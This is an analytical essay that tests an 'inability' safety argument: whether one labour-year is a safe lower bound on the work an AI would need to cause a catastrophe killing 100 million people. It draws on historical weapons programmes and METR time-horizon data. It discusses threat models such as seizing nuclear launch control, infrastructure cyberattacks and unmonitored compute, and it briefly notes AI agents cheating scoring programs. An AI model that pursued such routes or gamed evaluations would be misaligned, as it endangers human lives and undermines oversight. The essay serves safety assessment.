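A catastrophe in Jurkovic's sense would be at least hundreds of times worse than any of these. It would kill more people than the Second World War, which killed roughly 70 to 85 million over six years. More than 100 million people served in the armed forces of that war. If they served for two years on average, they contributed more than 200 million labour-years, not counting the work of the people who made the weapons.

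The threshold is a fixed number, though, and the world now has more than three times as many people as it did during the war. The war killed about 3% of the world's population at the time, which would be around 250 million people today. So humans have caused something of this magnitude before, but only with whole countries organised for the purpose.

The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced collective farming and industrialisation, killed an estimated 15 to 55 million people around 1960. Nobody planned those deaths, but a few leaders could impose the policies that caused them because they controlled a state with millions of officials.

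Small groups without a state have never come close to causing a catastrophe. The deadliest terrorist attack in history, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, and a catastrophe would have to kill more than 30,000 times as many.

### Why the cheapest route matters

These cases show how much labour some projects take, which isn't enough to establish Jurkovic's one labour-year as a safe lower bound. A lower bound must hold for whichever workable project needs the least labour, even if nobody has thought of it yet.

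The labour a catastrophe requires is the labour needed for the quickest route that would work, measured in labour-years. Suppose there are three ways to cause a catastrophe, and they would take 200,000 labour-years, 5,000 labour-years and eight months of labour. The average is over 68,000 labour-years, but the lower bound of one labour-year is false, because an AI could choose the eight-month route. Defending the bound requires showing that every route that would work takes at least one labour-year, so examples of routes that take longer aren't enough.

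Failed attempts don't help much in estimating the labour needed either. Aum's failure after 60 labour-years of work doesn't prove that 60 is too little, because a more competent group might have done better in the same time. Bleek thinks the biological programme failed as much because of the cult's bungling as because of the difficulty of the work. He also thinks several other obstacles stood between the cult and a successful attack, so greater competence at any one stage would probably not have been enough.

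Real projects also include work that a smaller project could leave out. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) cites an estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went on hiding the attack, so attackers who didn't mind being noticed could have avoided much of that cost. The Soviet headcount includes about 10,000 people at the Ministry of Agriculture who worked on weapons against crops and livestock. The Manhattan Project was urgent, so it funded several approaches at once before anyone knew which would succeed.

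Savings like these could reduce the labour a project needs several-fold, but not from 200,000 labour-years to one. If a route that takes less than one labour-year exists, it is probably a different kind of project. The reader who accepted the third step of Jurkovic's argument but disputed the fourth suggested that coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure around the world could kill 100 million people.

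NotPetya makes this idea more plausible, because a few developers did damage in dozens of countries. But such an attack is still far from killing people on a vast scale. The Irregular Warfare Initiative found that the shipping company Maersk, one of the best-known victims, lost about 1% of its annual revenue. To kill 100 million people, attackers would presumably have to cut off food, water or power to a large part of the world for a long time, while engineers worked to restore them. Most of the attackers' labour might go into countering those repairs after the first day.

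### What the absence of past cases shows

Nobody has ever caused a catastrophe with a small amount of labour. This could be because it is very hard, or because hardly anyone capable of it has tried.

Past failures are strong evidence that a catastrophe is hard to cause only if there have been many attempts. Suppose that three competent groups have seriously tried to kill 100 million people. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the chance that all three would fail is 73%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it is 99.7%. Three failures therefore raise the odds of the 0.1% rate relative to the 10% rate by a factor of only about 1.4, which is very weak evidence. A hundred failures would be strong evidence, because at a 10% success rate they would all fail only about once in 38,000 times.

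Even three may be too many, since Bleek counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax. One was Aum's, and the other was the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and media in 2001, which killed five people and don't look like an attempt to kill millions.

States have had far more capable people, but they have mostly lacked a reason to cause a catastrophe. Tens of thousands of Soviet staff spent two decades preparing weapons that their leaders never ordered them to use in a major war. The leaders held back out of restraint or fear of retaliation, so their decision is almost no evidence of how hard it would have been to kill 100 million people. The same is true of the countries that have kept nuclear weapons since 1945 without using them.

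The history of cyberattacks is more informative because there have been so many attackers. The Irregular Warfare Initiative lists 24 major cyber catastrophes since 1998, judged by cost, and only three of them were state operations that caused losses of $800 million or more. None of those three caused mass deaths. This is some evidence that damaging computers doesn't easily harm people, although most of the attackers wanted money or disruption and may have preferred not to kill anyone.

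Ordinary terrorism is even stronger evidence, though about a lower level of harm. Over several decades, many groups have tried to kill as many people as they could, and none has killed 10,000 in one attack. If that is hard for small groups with guns and explosives, killing 100 million is presumably much harder. This inference is weaker for methods that few groups have tried.

There may also have been attempts that nobody knows about. The police didn't notice Aum's first biological attacks in 1990, and they didn't test samples from a later one until after the subway attack in 1995. The first major defector from the Soviet programme said it was ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Secret failures would be reassuring, because they would mean more people had tried and failed than the record shows.

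If killing 100 million people is hard for everybody, it is probably hard for an AI with similar abilities. But if people have been safe mainly because those capable of it didn't want to do it, that protection might not extend to an AI with different aims. Jurkovic's argument is supposed to hold whatever the AI wants, so it can rely only on the part of the historical record that reflects difficulty, and nobody knows how large that part is.

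### Work that people have already done

An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and crews can launch land-based missiles within minutes of receiving the order. A full exchange with Russia would very probably kill more than 100 million people. If giving the order takes ten minutes, that is one twelve-thousandth of a labour-year.

The order does not refute the labour-year bound, because it achieves nothing without the missiles, the warheads and the trained crews. Scientists, engineers, builders and soldiers have worked to provide these since the 1940s. The Manhattan Project, which began this work, took 200,000 labour-years, and the total for today's arsenals must run to many millions.

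A nuclear war takes either ten minutes or millions of labour-years, depending on whether one counts the work already done to build the weapons. The larger figure helps explain how humans became able to destroy themselves, but it is the wrong one for Jurkovic's argument. His fourth step compares the required labour with what an AI can do, so only the work left for the AI matters.

Ten minutes is also the wrong figure for an AI, because it counts only the work left for a president, who already has launch authority. An AI on a company's servers has no such authority, so it would first have to take control of the weapons or get someone with launch authority to use them. Nuclear states have spent decades making both very difficult. Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much labour either would take, and it could be far more than a year.

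The same distinction applies to the historical figures. The Manhattan Project's total is the labour it took to build atomic bombs when none existed. It would be a poor estimate of the labour needed to start a nuclear war today, when the weapons already exist.

Building on earlier work doesn't always save much labour. Soviet scientists knew that an atomic bomb was possible, and spies had given them a lot of information about the American design. Yet Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet bomb project used about 600,000 people, more than the American one. Other people's knowledge can replace research, but someone still has to build the factories. An AI likewise starts with much of humanity's published knowledge, which saves it years of study but doesn't give it any equipment.

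Past labour can also make the attacker's job harder. People have built hospitals, vaccine factories, backup generators and bank security to prevent disasters or recover from them. An AI planning a catastrophe would have to overcome these defences as well as exploit existing weapons and tools.

The labour remaining for an AI system to cause a catastrophe can change even if its abilities stay the same. If a government let an AI system launch weapons by itself, the remaining labour could drop from years to minutes. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which helps to keep the remaining labour high. A company also reduces the remaining labour, though with less at stake, when it gives an AI system the passwords to a power station or a water supply. A bound based on remaining labour therefore has to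 specify what the AI can already control.

Some of the worst risks may need hardly any new labour. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system gave a false warning of incoming American missiles, without any work by an attacker. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. It is unclear whether a different officer's report would have led to a launch, since other people would also have had to believe it. But the incident shows that the use of weapons that took a very large amount of labour to build can depend on a single judgement.

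### Is one labour-year low enough?

Jurkovic's figure is below the estimate for every project in the table, including the two with no known deaths. It is about 1/60 of the low estimate for Aum and 1/200,000 of the estimate for the Manhattan Project. An AI that had to build its own means of killing 100 million people, with no special access to weapons or infrastructure, would almost certainly need more than a year of human labour. For that case, choosing one labour-year rather than a century was sensible.

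Cutting the estimate a hundredfold is a good correction for overestimating the labour a large project needs, but the argument could still fail for routes that depend mainly on work people have already done. If the AI can misuse an existing system, the labour needed might be a week or a day. The amount would depend on how well people had secured the system, which we can't infer from the labour it took to build.

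Short of a catastrophe, the most direct evidence that one labour-year is too high would be a credible plan that takes less. Nobody should publish such a plan or try it out, but a government could ask people with security clearances to list possible routes and estimate the skilled labour that each would still require. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend asking a red team to list an AI's strategies. If experts from several fields independently found a route that took a few months of labour, the bound would be too high, even if they also found many routes that needed more.

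A smaller disaster could also be evidence against the bound. If a few people killed 50,000 others after a month's work, the important question would be whether a second month would have killed many more. An attack limited by the size of one building would be weak evidence about catastrophes, but one that spread by itself until the authorities stopped it would be alarming. The bound should also be lowered if an AI gained control of something that millions of lives depend on, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

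How much a lower figure would matter depends on how close AI systems already are. If the route requiring the least labour took one month of skilled work, or 167 hours, an AI with the 40-hour time horizon of late 2026 would fall short by a factor of about four instead of fifty.

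## How task competence is measured and where AI stands

That factor of fifty depends on METR's November 2026 figure of about a working week. METR mainly tests software work, but an AI trying to cause a catastrophe would also have to do many other things.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues used about 170, which take humans between one second and 16 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task comes with full instructions and a clear test of success that a computer can run.

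METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. If several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For two people who took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. When a task has no reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the time the task took someone who was checking it for errors.

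Next, METR connects the AI to software that lets it run programs and see the results, and has it attempt each task six times, for about a thousand attempts in total. Staff then look for cheating, because an AI sometimes gets the scoring program to register a success without doing the work. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits the success curve and reads off the 50% point. The curve compares task lengths by ratio. If an AI succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of nine-hour tasks, its time horizon is about three hours, because three hours is three times one hour and a third of nine. METR can estimate this without any three-hour tasks, but it needs some tasks that the AI usually completes and some that it usually fails.

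### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024.

In January 2026, METR expanded the collection to 228 tasks and recalculated the time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's rose from a little over two hours to more than three and a half, although the model itself had not changed. With the new figure, Jurkovic's margin would have been about 560 instead of 880.

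Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this was twice the estimate for the previous leader, which was only two months older. The table gives METR's results for five models up to that point and shows how far each falls below 2,000 hours.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval | Margin |
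|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 34,000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 2,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 560 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 375 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 170 |

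By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update by Kinniment, Jurkovic and nine colleagues was meant to fix this. The new collection has tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, and more open-ended work. The working-week figure, which Faisal takes from the technology news site The Information, applies to recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He adds that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

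Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reached a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours by converting Anthropic's internal index of its models' abilities into hours. The conversion relies on how such scores corresponded to METR's earlier results, so his estimate isn't independent confirmation.

### How precise the figures are

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. If an AI fails only a few tasks, those failures determine where the curve crosses 50%, so a slightly different selection of tasks could move that point a long way. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

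The upper end of the interval matters most for an inability argument. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 66 hours, the margin had already shrunk to a factor of 30 by February 2026, compared with a factor of 400 if its time horizon was 5 hours.

With so few difficult tasks left, the details of the calculation also started to matter more. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

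A bigger problem is that METR has only a rough idea of how long the longest tasks take people. The January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. The other times were estimates, as are most of those in the November collection. Long tasks are expensive to time, since a single 100-hour task means paying a skilled professional for two and a half weeks, and that person may fail to complete it.

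*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, recalculates METR's results to test how much they depend on the estimates of how long humans take on each task. If those estimates were systematically wrong by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The November figure would then be between 17 and 92 hours, and the margin between 22 and 115.

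ErnestScribbler also looked at testers who gave up or failed. METR leaves them out when it averages the times, although a task that someone fails after six hours probably takes longer than six hours. Including them raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's reason for excluding them is that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

Witkin considers the human times one of the measure's worst flaws. He objects that METR based its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers" and concludes that the benchmark barely helps judge whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or become dangerous.

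A METR researcher's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations contains the best reply. The tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in the human times would barely change the estimate of how fast AI is improving. ErnestScribbler's results support this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But both writers caution, in similar terms, that the doubling time could be wrong too if METR has misjudged the human times for the long tasks in particular, for instance because it gave those tasks to stronger testers.

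This is a good defence of the trend, which METR's researcher considers the paper's most important result. It is less useful for Jurkovic's argument, because the margin depends on the time horizon itself. When the margin was several hundredfold, a twofold error hardly mattered. At 50-fold it matters more, though it still wouldn't bring current models anywhere near 2,000 hours.

### Whose hours count

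METR's testers are skilled, but they have never seen the code before and have no colleagues to ask. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project could be up to ten times faster, according to one estimate.

Jurkovic's labour-year is a year of skilled work, but he doesn't specify whether the workers already know the project. If he meant specialists who have spent their careers on the subject, what they do in 2,000 hours might take METR's newcomers up to 20,000. The larger figure would then be the right one to compare with METR's time horizons, and the margin would be 500 instead of 50.

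This would probably be too generous. Nobody has experience of causing a catastrophe, so even specialists would be new to much of the work. An AI would also learn about its own project as it worked, at least if it kept good notes. But the correction can only make the required time horizon longer, so ignoring it is the cautious choice.

### Other kinds of work

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied its method to tasks outside its usual collection. Time horizons were about the same for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, partly because of the models' poor perception. Despite these differences, time horizons grew at similar rates across different kinds of work.

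If the gap between software and visual computer use is still as large as it was in 2025, a model with a 40-hour time horizon in software has a time horizon of only 24 to 60 minutes in visual computer use. The gap may well have narrowed since. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the work people pay for.

Time horizons sometimes don't seem to work at all. When OpenAI tested AI models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from real freelance programming jobs, the models were no more likely to succeed at cheap jobs than at expensive ones. Expensive jobs presumably take longer, so the success rate should have fallen as the price rose. METR's researcher couldn't explain the result.

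Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks. A program can also pass every automatic test and still be too badly written to use, and METR later found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on such tests.

Making the tests more realistic is hard because AI companies can train a model on any task that a computer can score. Models get a lot of practice at such tasks, so a benchmark made of them tends to overestimate how well models do on other work.

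In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to treating software results as a measure of general ability. Claude Mythos Preview may be able to do 16-hour programming tasks, but Marcus points out that this doesn't show it can watch a two-hour film nobody has seen before and discuss the plot sensibly.

The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability that its researchers could use, and its staff scored the designs. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

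A year earlier, however, METR had rated the designs "clearly below the bar". Newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", though METR still wouldn't use what they produced. It is hard to tell how quickly models will improve, because there are only a few such tasks and people have to score the answers by hand. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on such work will remain hard to establish.

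AI's judgement improves more slowly than its programming, partly because of how companies train it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This works well when a computer can check within minutes whether a program runs, but badly for choosing a research direction, where it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good and even then people may disagree.

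### AI in real workplaces

Benchmarks can only imitate real work, so data on the tasks people give AI in their jobs are valuable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents complete research tasks at the company without a person stepping in. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated they would take a person. For tasks of two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

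Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but only 35% of the time at launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

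One of the lowest rates was 25%, for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The rate is probably low because working in a large company's code is harder than doing a self-contained task. A change in one place can break something elsewhere, and much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Unfamiliarity with the subject can't explain the result, because this is software work.

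A rough extrapolation from only two OpenAI figures from October suggests that the company's agents succeed half the time at tasks of a little over two hours. If that is about right, the margin in OpenAI's offices is around 900, almost exactly what it was on METR's tasks when Jurkovic wrote his post more than a year earlier.

The same calculation for March gives a bit less than an hour, so the agents improved quickly, but some of the improvement may not be real. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the rise could come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. People who have worked with agents for months learn what the agents do well and give them more of those tasks. But researchers may also trust better agents with harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

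Agents with a success rate below 50% can still be useful. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having both a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. An agent is fast, and a researcher who gets a bad result can explain the problem and ask again. The researchers still supplied most of the judgement. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea, though for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with the AI.

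In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart misleads people about what AI can do. On real work, the task length at which AI succeeded 80% of the time was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

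Much of this gap could come from the difference between newcomers and insiders. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, so a task that would take one of METR's testers ten hours might take them one. Naam acknowledges this and correctly replies that the gaps are far more than tenfold. But dividing them by ten leaves only a factor of three or four to be explained by everything else, including messy code and vague instructions.

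The choice of 80% also makes the gap look bigger. On OpenAI's real tasks, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 46% to 35% when the length doubles, so the agents reach 80% only on very short tasks. At a 50% success rate, the task length is about 40 hours on METR's tasks and a little over two hours on OpenAI's, a gap of about 18 times. If insiders really are ten times faster, the remaining gap is less than a factor of two.

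But ten is the top of the estimated range, so this is the most favourable version of the reply. Naam is also right that anyone who reads "40 hours" as a week of an experienced employee's work will expect too much. METR's researcher had already warned in January that an AI's time horizon isn't the length of task people can safely hand over to it. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

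Naam also points out that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. The difference between newcomers and insiders can't explain this, because if insiders were faster by a constant factor, the figure should have grown at the same rate as the trend. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed what they delegated, but the slower growth is a reason to doubt that progress on benchmarks carries over fully to real work.

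### Which gaps matter for a catastrophe

Causing a catastrophe would be more like the work in OpenAI's offices than like METR's tasks, and harder than either, because people would try to stop the AI. Even so, the true margin could be less than 900, because some of the weaknesses that hold AI back in an office would matter much less to an AI trying to cause harm.

An AI that is bad at visual computer use, such as clicking through websites, can often do the same thing by writing a program or typing commands, and someone attacking a computer network would mostly work that way anyway. An AI that can't handle physical objects can pay a person to do it. Weaknesses like these rule out some plans and slow down others, but an AI could choose a plan that doesn't depend on the skills it lacks.

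Messy code may not matter much either, because an attacker may need a program to work only once, while an employer needs other people to be able to understand and maintain it for years. Attackers who write malicious software also get quick feedback, since they can test it on a copy of the target. AI companies can train models on this sort of task, and METR's collection includes cybersecurity tasks. So METR's headline figure is probably a better guide to this part of an attack than OpenAI's office data. Even so, that figure is far short of a project like Stuxnet, which took its core team an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 hours.

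Poor judgement is much harder to avoid. An AI planning a catastrophe would have to choose between plans it could not fully test, guess how governments would react, and decide whether a setback was a reason to change course. The closest task in METR's results is designing a useful test of AI ability, which is a little like this because nobody can check the answer quickly. Models went from clearly inadequate to borderline at this task in about a year. But like every task in the original collection, it has no opponent, so models could do well at it and remain easy to outwit.

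An AI's weak judgement gives much less protection against misuse, because a person can supply the judgement, as OpenAI's researchers do. The survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest AI to a human engineer may be a better guide to the risk of misuse than the rate at which the agents finish work alone.

For an AI acting by itself, the evidence supports a margin between 50 and 900, depending on how much the work resembles METR's tasks. Someone deciding whether a model is safe should use a figure near 50, or closer to 20 to allow for errors in the human times, because overestimating the margin is more dangerous than underestimating it. The workplace data give some hope that the real margin is larger, but an AI company shouldn't rely on them until someone has checked that its models are equally weak at the work an attack would involve.

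## Total labour and the hardest single task

These margins all compare an AI's time horizon with 2,000 hours, the total labour in a one-year project. But a project can take 2,000 hours without containing any task that takes longer than a day. The reader who disputed the fourth step of the argument made this point in a comment on Jurkovic's post, originally titled *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term*. The reader's example was writing a billion words of fiction, which AI systems could already do in 2025.

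A person who writes 1,000 words an hour would need a million hours, or 500 labour-years, to write a billion words. An AI can write them as 500,000 stories of 2,000 words, each of which would take a person two hours. It would need a time horizon of a million hours, about 500,000 times what the best models had when Jurkovic wrote, only if the required time horizon equalled the total labour.

The same billion words would be much harder to write as 10,000 novels. The total is still 500 labour-years, but each novel takes at least 100 hours, and the writer has to remember in chapter 30 what happened in chapter 2. A billion-word saga with a single plot might require a time horizon of centuries.

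Suppose a project consists of tasks that can't be broken down further, which take a skilled person t₁, t₂, …, tₙ hours. Jurkovic requires the AI's time horizon to be at least t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ. The commenter requires it only to be at least as long as the longest task. The two requirements are the same only if the project is a single task.

If the commenter is right, people might not be safe even if a catastrophe required Jurkovic's full century of labour. A century of labour is 200,000 hours, which could consist of 5,000 tasks of 40 hours each, about the time horizon of recent models. The total amount of labour wouldn't stop those models, but they would still fail at many of the tasks, and someone would have to work out what the tasks were.

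### How long the longest task might be

The commenter doubted that causing a catastrophe would involve a year-long task that can't be split into shorter ones, or that such tasks exist at all. They expected that once AI systems were reliable at month-long tasks, task length would limit them no more than it limits people. They thought it unlikely but possible that reliability at week-long tasks would be enough.

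Current models have reached a week on METR's tasks, but they succeed at tasks of that length only half the time, which is far from the reliable success the commenter meant. When another reader asked about the claim, the commenter said it was more about a "true" time horizon than METR's measurements, though also fairly plausible for well-defined remote work in AI research.

The way people work partly supports the commenter. Nobody keeps a year of work in their head, so people write things down and hand over to someone else when they leave. Hanford's construction workers turned over rapidly, but its reactors still made the plutonium for one of the two bombs. The people in charge changed much less. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, and Robert Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos from 1943 until after the bombs fell. Their jobs may have been single tasks that lasted for years,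 or nobody may have had a reason to replace them.

If the longest task in a catastrophe takes a month, the margin falls from between 50 and 900 to between 4 and 75. METR may have had a similar length in mind. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of time horizons as a measure, reports METR's suggestion that an AI might need a time horizon of one month to harm society catastrophically, and tens of hours to automate much of AI research. Models have since reached time horizons of tens of hours.

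For the worldwide cyberattacks on infrastructure, the commenter's example of a catastrophe without an especially long task, they named four obstacles that an AI would have faced in 2025:

- programming skill
- making a reasonable plan and carrying it out without blundering
- getting enough computing power that nobody monitors
- alignment, since an AI with good aims wouldn't attempt it

They expected planning to depend most on time horizon, but they wouldn't have been very surprised if a model that could carry out the attack was still unreliable at day-long AI research tasks. They considered the scenario very unlikely in the near term.

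An argument that an AI would be unable to cause a catastrophe can't rely on alignment, and programming skill has improved a great deal since 2025. Obtaining unmonitored computing power remains an obstacle, given how fragile METR expected rogue deployments to be. The rest of the argument depends mostly on the difficulty of planning. Planning might be a fairly short task if one attack did all the damage, but a very long one if the AI had to stay ahead of engineers who spent months restoring power and water.

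### Joining the pieces

A defender of the labour-year bound can reply, as with an AI that delegates to people, that dividing the project, combining the results and reacting to opponents may together be a task as long as the project itself.

Suppose that 30 authors each spend a few hours writing one chapter of a detective novel from a shared outline. Then the author of chapter 20 notices that the murderer could not have had the key, so chapters 3 and 8 have to change, and the new chapter 8 gives away a secret that chapter 25 depends on. To fix this, someone has to know the whole book. A better outline would have prevented the problem, but writing one means working out most of the plot in advance.

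Outlines are even less useful against opponents, because nobody can write down in advance what opponents will do. If a bank freezes an account, the planner has to work out which other parts of the plan needed the money, what investigators now know, and whether to carry on.

People also learn things during a long project that they never write down. This is probably one reason insiders can be so much faster than newcomers. An AI that starts each piece of work with only written notes is a newcomer every time, unless its notes are much better than most people's.

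METR's results partly support the defender. An AI agent taking METR's tests can make notes and divide up a task as it likes. If a 20-hour software task were just ten two-hour tasks in a row, a model that was very reliable at two-hour tasks should usually complete it. In practice, success rates fall as tasks get longer, partly because errors build up over many steps. Models may also divide the work badly or lose track of it.

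METR's self-contained tasks don't measure how well an AI would run a project with many workers. Both sides can use METR's point that most months-long work is collaborative. It means that people routinely divide long projects into parts that one person can do, which the commenter says is possible. But it also means that a long time horizon on METR's tasks doesn't prove that an AI can get several workers to follow one plan.

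Still, a manager who spends two hours a week coordinating a project puts in about 100 hours over a year. If good notes are enough to pick up where the last meeting ended, this is 50 separate two-hour tasks. Otherwise, it is one 100-hour task, two and a half times the time horizon of current models. A single task would reach 2,000 hours only if the plan were so complicated that one mind had to work on it full time for a year. Such plans may exist, but an AI could choose a simpler one.

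### Large projects that AI has completed

In 2026, AI agents finished several projects that would have taken people far longer than a week. These projects are a better test of the two views than invented examples.

One was in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended instead of only testing it. Such proofs have historically taken experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company.

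Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to try to crash it. It turned these tests into exact specifications and proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not cause a crash under stated conditions, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof. Ordinary testing had missed some of these bugs for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input.

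For comparison, people spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4's 8,700 lines of code required 200,000 lines of proof. Claude proved much narrower properties, and only for single-threaded programs in a simulated environment, so the equivalent human labour can't be estimated by multiplying 20 person-years by 123 libraries. But even if an expert needed just one month per library, the project would have taken about ten person-years.

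The libraries were separate, though, so a failed proof about an image decoder did not affect the other proofs. Like the half a million short stories, this project shows that total labour doesn't determine the required time horizon, but it helps little in judging plans whose parts depend on each other.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a better test because its parts have to fit together. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024, mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard began translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and expected the work to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude, working as dozens of agents, completed a Lean proof in 11 days. The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, or about 440 lines per theorem. The only mathematical help from people was an occasional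 instruction about which part to do next.

Claude's first attempts failed in the way a defender of the bound would predict. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Only about 7% of the substantive lines in the finished proof come from those attempts.

The researchers overcame this serious coordination problem with what amounts to good record-keeping, without needing a model with a longer time horizon. They switched to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent could use the graph to decide what to prove next without remembering the rest of the project. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language so that other agents could find and reuse it.

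Claude also had the advantage of an existing plan, a simplified version of Wiles's proof, so people had done the hardest thinking decades earlier. Part of that thinking is a good candidate for a year-long irreducible task. After a reviewer's question exposed a gap in his first version, Wiles spent a year trying to repair it, at first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had discarded would work.

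In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they worked on it for about six weeks, with Alpöge steering the search and Claude proposing and developing arguments. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote, as quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had spent nearly 12 years on a proof without AI and hadn't finished writing it.

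This proof is better evidence for the commenter's claim than the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, because nobody could have listed its steps in advance and handed them out as week-long tasks. But Alpöge was involved throughout, and it is hard to tell how far Claude would have got without someone to choose directions.

### What many copies can do

An AI company can run thousands of identically trained copies of a model, whereas training thousands of human specialists takes years. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* cites a report in The Guardian that OpenAI used 10,000 AI systems and $15 million in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Metz's *Cyber Defence* reports that OpenAI's technology solved the problem in less than a week. If all 10,000 systems ran for a full week, they used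 about 190 years of machine time.

Copies of a model are most useful when the work divides easily. Fifty copies could each take a 40-hour piece of a 2,000-hour project, and the whole project would take no longer than the slowest piece. If every piece needs the result of the one before, only one copy can work at a time. And if one piece is too hard for the model, all the copies may get stuck on it.

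Copies of an AI can still make some tasks reducible that look irreducible when one person does them. Wiles spent much of his year looking for a repair in the wrong places. If enough mathematicians of his ability had been working on the problem, one of them could have gone back to the discarded approach in the first week. So a problem that took one person a year doesn't necessarily require anyone to work on it for that long.

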